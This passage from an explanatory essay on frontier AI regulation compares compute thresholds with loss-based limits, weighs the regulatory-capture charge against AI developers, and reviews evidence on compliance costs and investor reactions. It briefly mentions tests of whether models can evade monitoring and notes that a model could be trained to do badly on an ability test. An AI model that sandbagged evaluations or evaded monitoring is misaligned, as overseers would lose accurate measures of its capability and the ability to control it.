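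A fixed threshold can also cover too many developers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and cheaper computing puts more developers above that threshold each year. The Red Flag Act did similar damage by applying rules for heavy engines to light cars. To keep the rules current, the European Commission can change its threshold, and a California department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

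### Should developers limit perplexity instead?

OpenAI has suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of how much computing it took. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers its perplexity to 2.

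Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model gives the correct text about 16 percent more probability on average.

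Pachocki would base the developers' shared limits on loss and other measurements. Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

Perplexity solves the drift problem, since a limit of 0.70 is equally strict whether a developer reaches it through better chips or better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out two weaknesses. Loss depends on the text a developer tests on and how its model divides that text, so one company's figure can't be compared with another's. Perplexity also covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, to teach the model to solve problems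 and write code.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives their loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests, as Faisal (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

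| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Such a limit could lead developers to train smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning on them, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

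This is a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's plan, which includes other measurements. These examples also date from a period when most of OpenAI's progress came from the stages after pretraining, and Mowshowitz notes that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan would replace a single limit with an ability score for the finished model, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside assessors working inside the companies would check the results. Developers could game an ability score too, for example by training a model to do badly on the test.

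The companies also have a commercial interest in which measure is chosen, because any limit would stop one of them before the other. Outsiders can't tell which, because the losses of the two companies' models aren't comparable. An agreement will probably need a neutral tester with its own secret test text, and neither company has accepted one yet.

### The capture charge

Critics of these proposals often say that the leading developers want rules because rules would hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. He recently accepted that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks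 Warns* (2026) reprints the post). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic in November 2025 of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

David Sacks argues that fixed compliance costs would weigh more heavily on smaller AI developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his claim that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, so smaller companies would pay for rules meant for the largest ones. If tests, paperwork and audits cost every covered developer $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 percent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 10 percent.

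Anthropic's disclosure four days after Sacks spoke weakens his comparison with leading models. If most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they used less than ten times the 10²⁵ threshold. A start-up that crosses the threshold may therefore be closer to the frontier than Sacks assumed. But the disclosure also supports his worry about cost, because a model that is cheap to train can come from a company with little money for lawyers.

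Developers mainly reply that they have backed exemptions for smaller companies. In October 2025 Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its $500 million revenue threshold. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That argument works well for start-ups that buy access to Claude, but poorly for those that want to compete with it.

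A revenue exemption would remove most of the problem Sacks describes. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore counts in its favour, though the low threshold it wrote into its own bill counts against it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would still have to show that the lower threshold serves Anthropic better than it serves the public.

People can also carry influence from one employer to another. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone acted improperly, since few people understand the subject. But a small group of experts who move between companies and regulators may come to share the same assumptions.

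### What evidence would settle it?

The closest evidence on fixed costs in a digital market comes from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect in 2018. The supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger and longer-lasting effects in Google's app store, where about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

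These results support Sacks's view of rules that apply to companies of every size, as the GDPR largely does. They are also consistent with Thomas's finding that small drug makers suffered most after 1962. They are much less informative about laws that exempt small companies.

An exemption can do harm if companies stay small to keep it. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) showed that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. If AI developers began to cluster just below 10²⁵ operations or $500 million in revenue, the rules would appear to cost them more than the published fines and fees. Developers just above and just below a threshold could also report their compliance spending. The charge of regulatory capture would be hard to sustain if the difference were $1 million, but serious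 if it were $50 million.

### Who would gain from which rule?

The answer depends on the kind of rule, and the charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for some kinds than others. The table assumes that a rule applies to every company selling in the country that passed it.

| Rule | Large closed developers | Start-ups training their own models | Makers of downloadable models | Chinese developers |
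|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared agent protocol | More useful products, but customers can switch | Can use existing tools at once | Can use existing tools at once | Can use existing tools at once |
| Disclosure with a revenue exemption | Small cost | Mostly exempt | Exempt if small | Covered only where they sell |
| Audits above a compute line, no exemption | Small cost, fewer rivals | Heavy cost | Heavy cost, and no way to recall a model | Covered only where they sell |
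| Speed limits on the strongest models | Lose part of their lead | Time to catch up | Time to catch up | Gain most if outside the rule |

Speed limits are hard to explain as regulatory capture, because they constrain the leading developers. The best downloadable Chinese model trails the best public models by three months, and Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is almost as long. A leader that waited while a Chinese rival did not could lose much of its advantage. Faisal reports that Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by six weeks, which puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage.

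American developers therefore have the same problem that DuPont had with CFCs, and need a rule that also covers foreign competitors. A treaty would have to detect secret training, and most proposals would do that by watching large data centres. Anthropic's figures make this harder. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train them. Vladimir Nesov replied that this is true of most Claude models but probably not the strongest, which may still need several times as much. If so, monitoring could still catch attempts to build the strongest models, though for less time than its supporters had hoped.

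Chinese makers of downloadable models could also lose if Western banks and hospitals came to require certified models. A company that can't monitor or withdraw a model once it has been downloaded might fail to qualify, however good the model is. American developers would gain, and customers might pay more. Customers would get something for the extra money only if the certificate identified safer models.

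### What investors make of it

Market prices have so far provided little evidence of how AI rules affect developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or signed SB 53, so nobody could run the kind of study that Greenstone and colleagues ran on the 1964 disclosure law. The companies' valuations came from funding rounds months apart. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, just before SB 53 became law, and at $380 billion the following February. The law evidently didn't scare investors away, but sales were growing so fast that they would hide any effect it had on the valuation, positive or negative.

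The clearest event study concerns companies that use AI. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies by how exposed their work was to generative AI. The more exposed companies earned returns about 9 percent lower during the ban. This is a surprisingly large effect for a short ban on a product four months old, and other news in those weeks may explain part of it. Investors apparently expected losing the tool to hurt these companies, but a ban is far harsher than an audit or a published safety plan.

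The investment firm Wedbush did not expect Amodei's November call for legislation to materially change Anthropic's revenue or computing costs in the near term, according to EconoTimes. Wedbush may think the rules would cost little, or it may doubt that Congress will pass them. An event study of a federal vote would have to separate the same two possibilities, and it would work best if some publicly traded developers fell below the bill's threshold.
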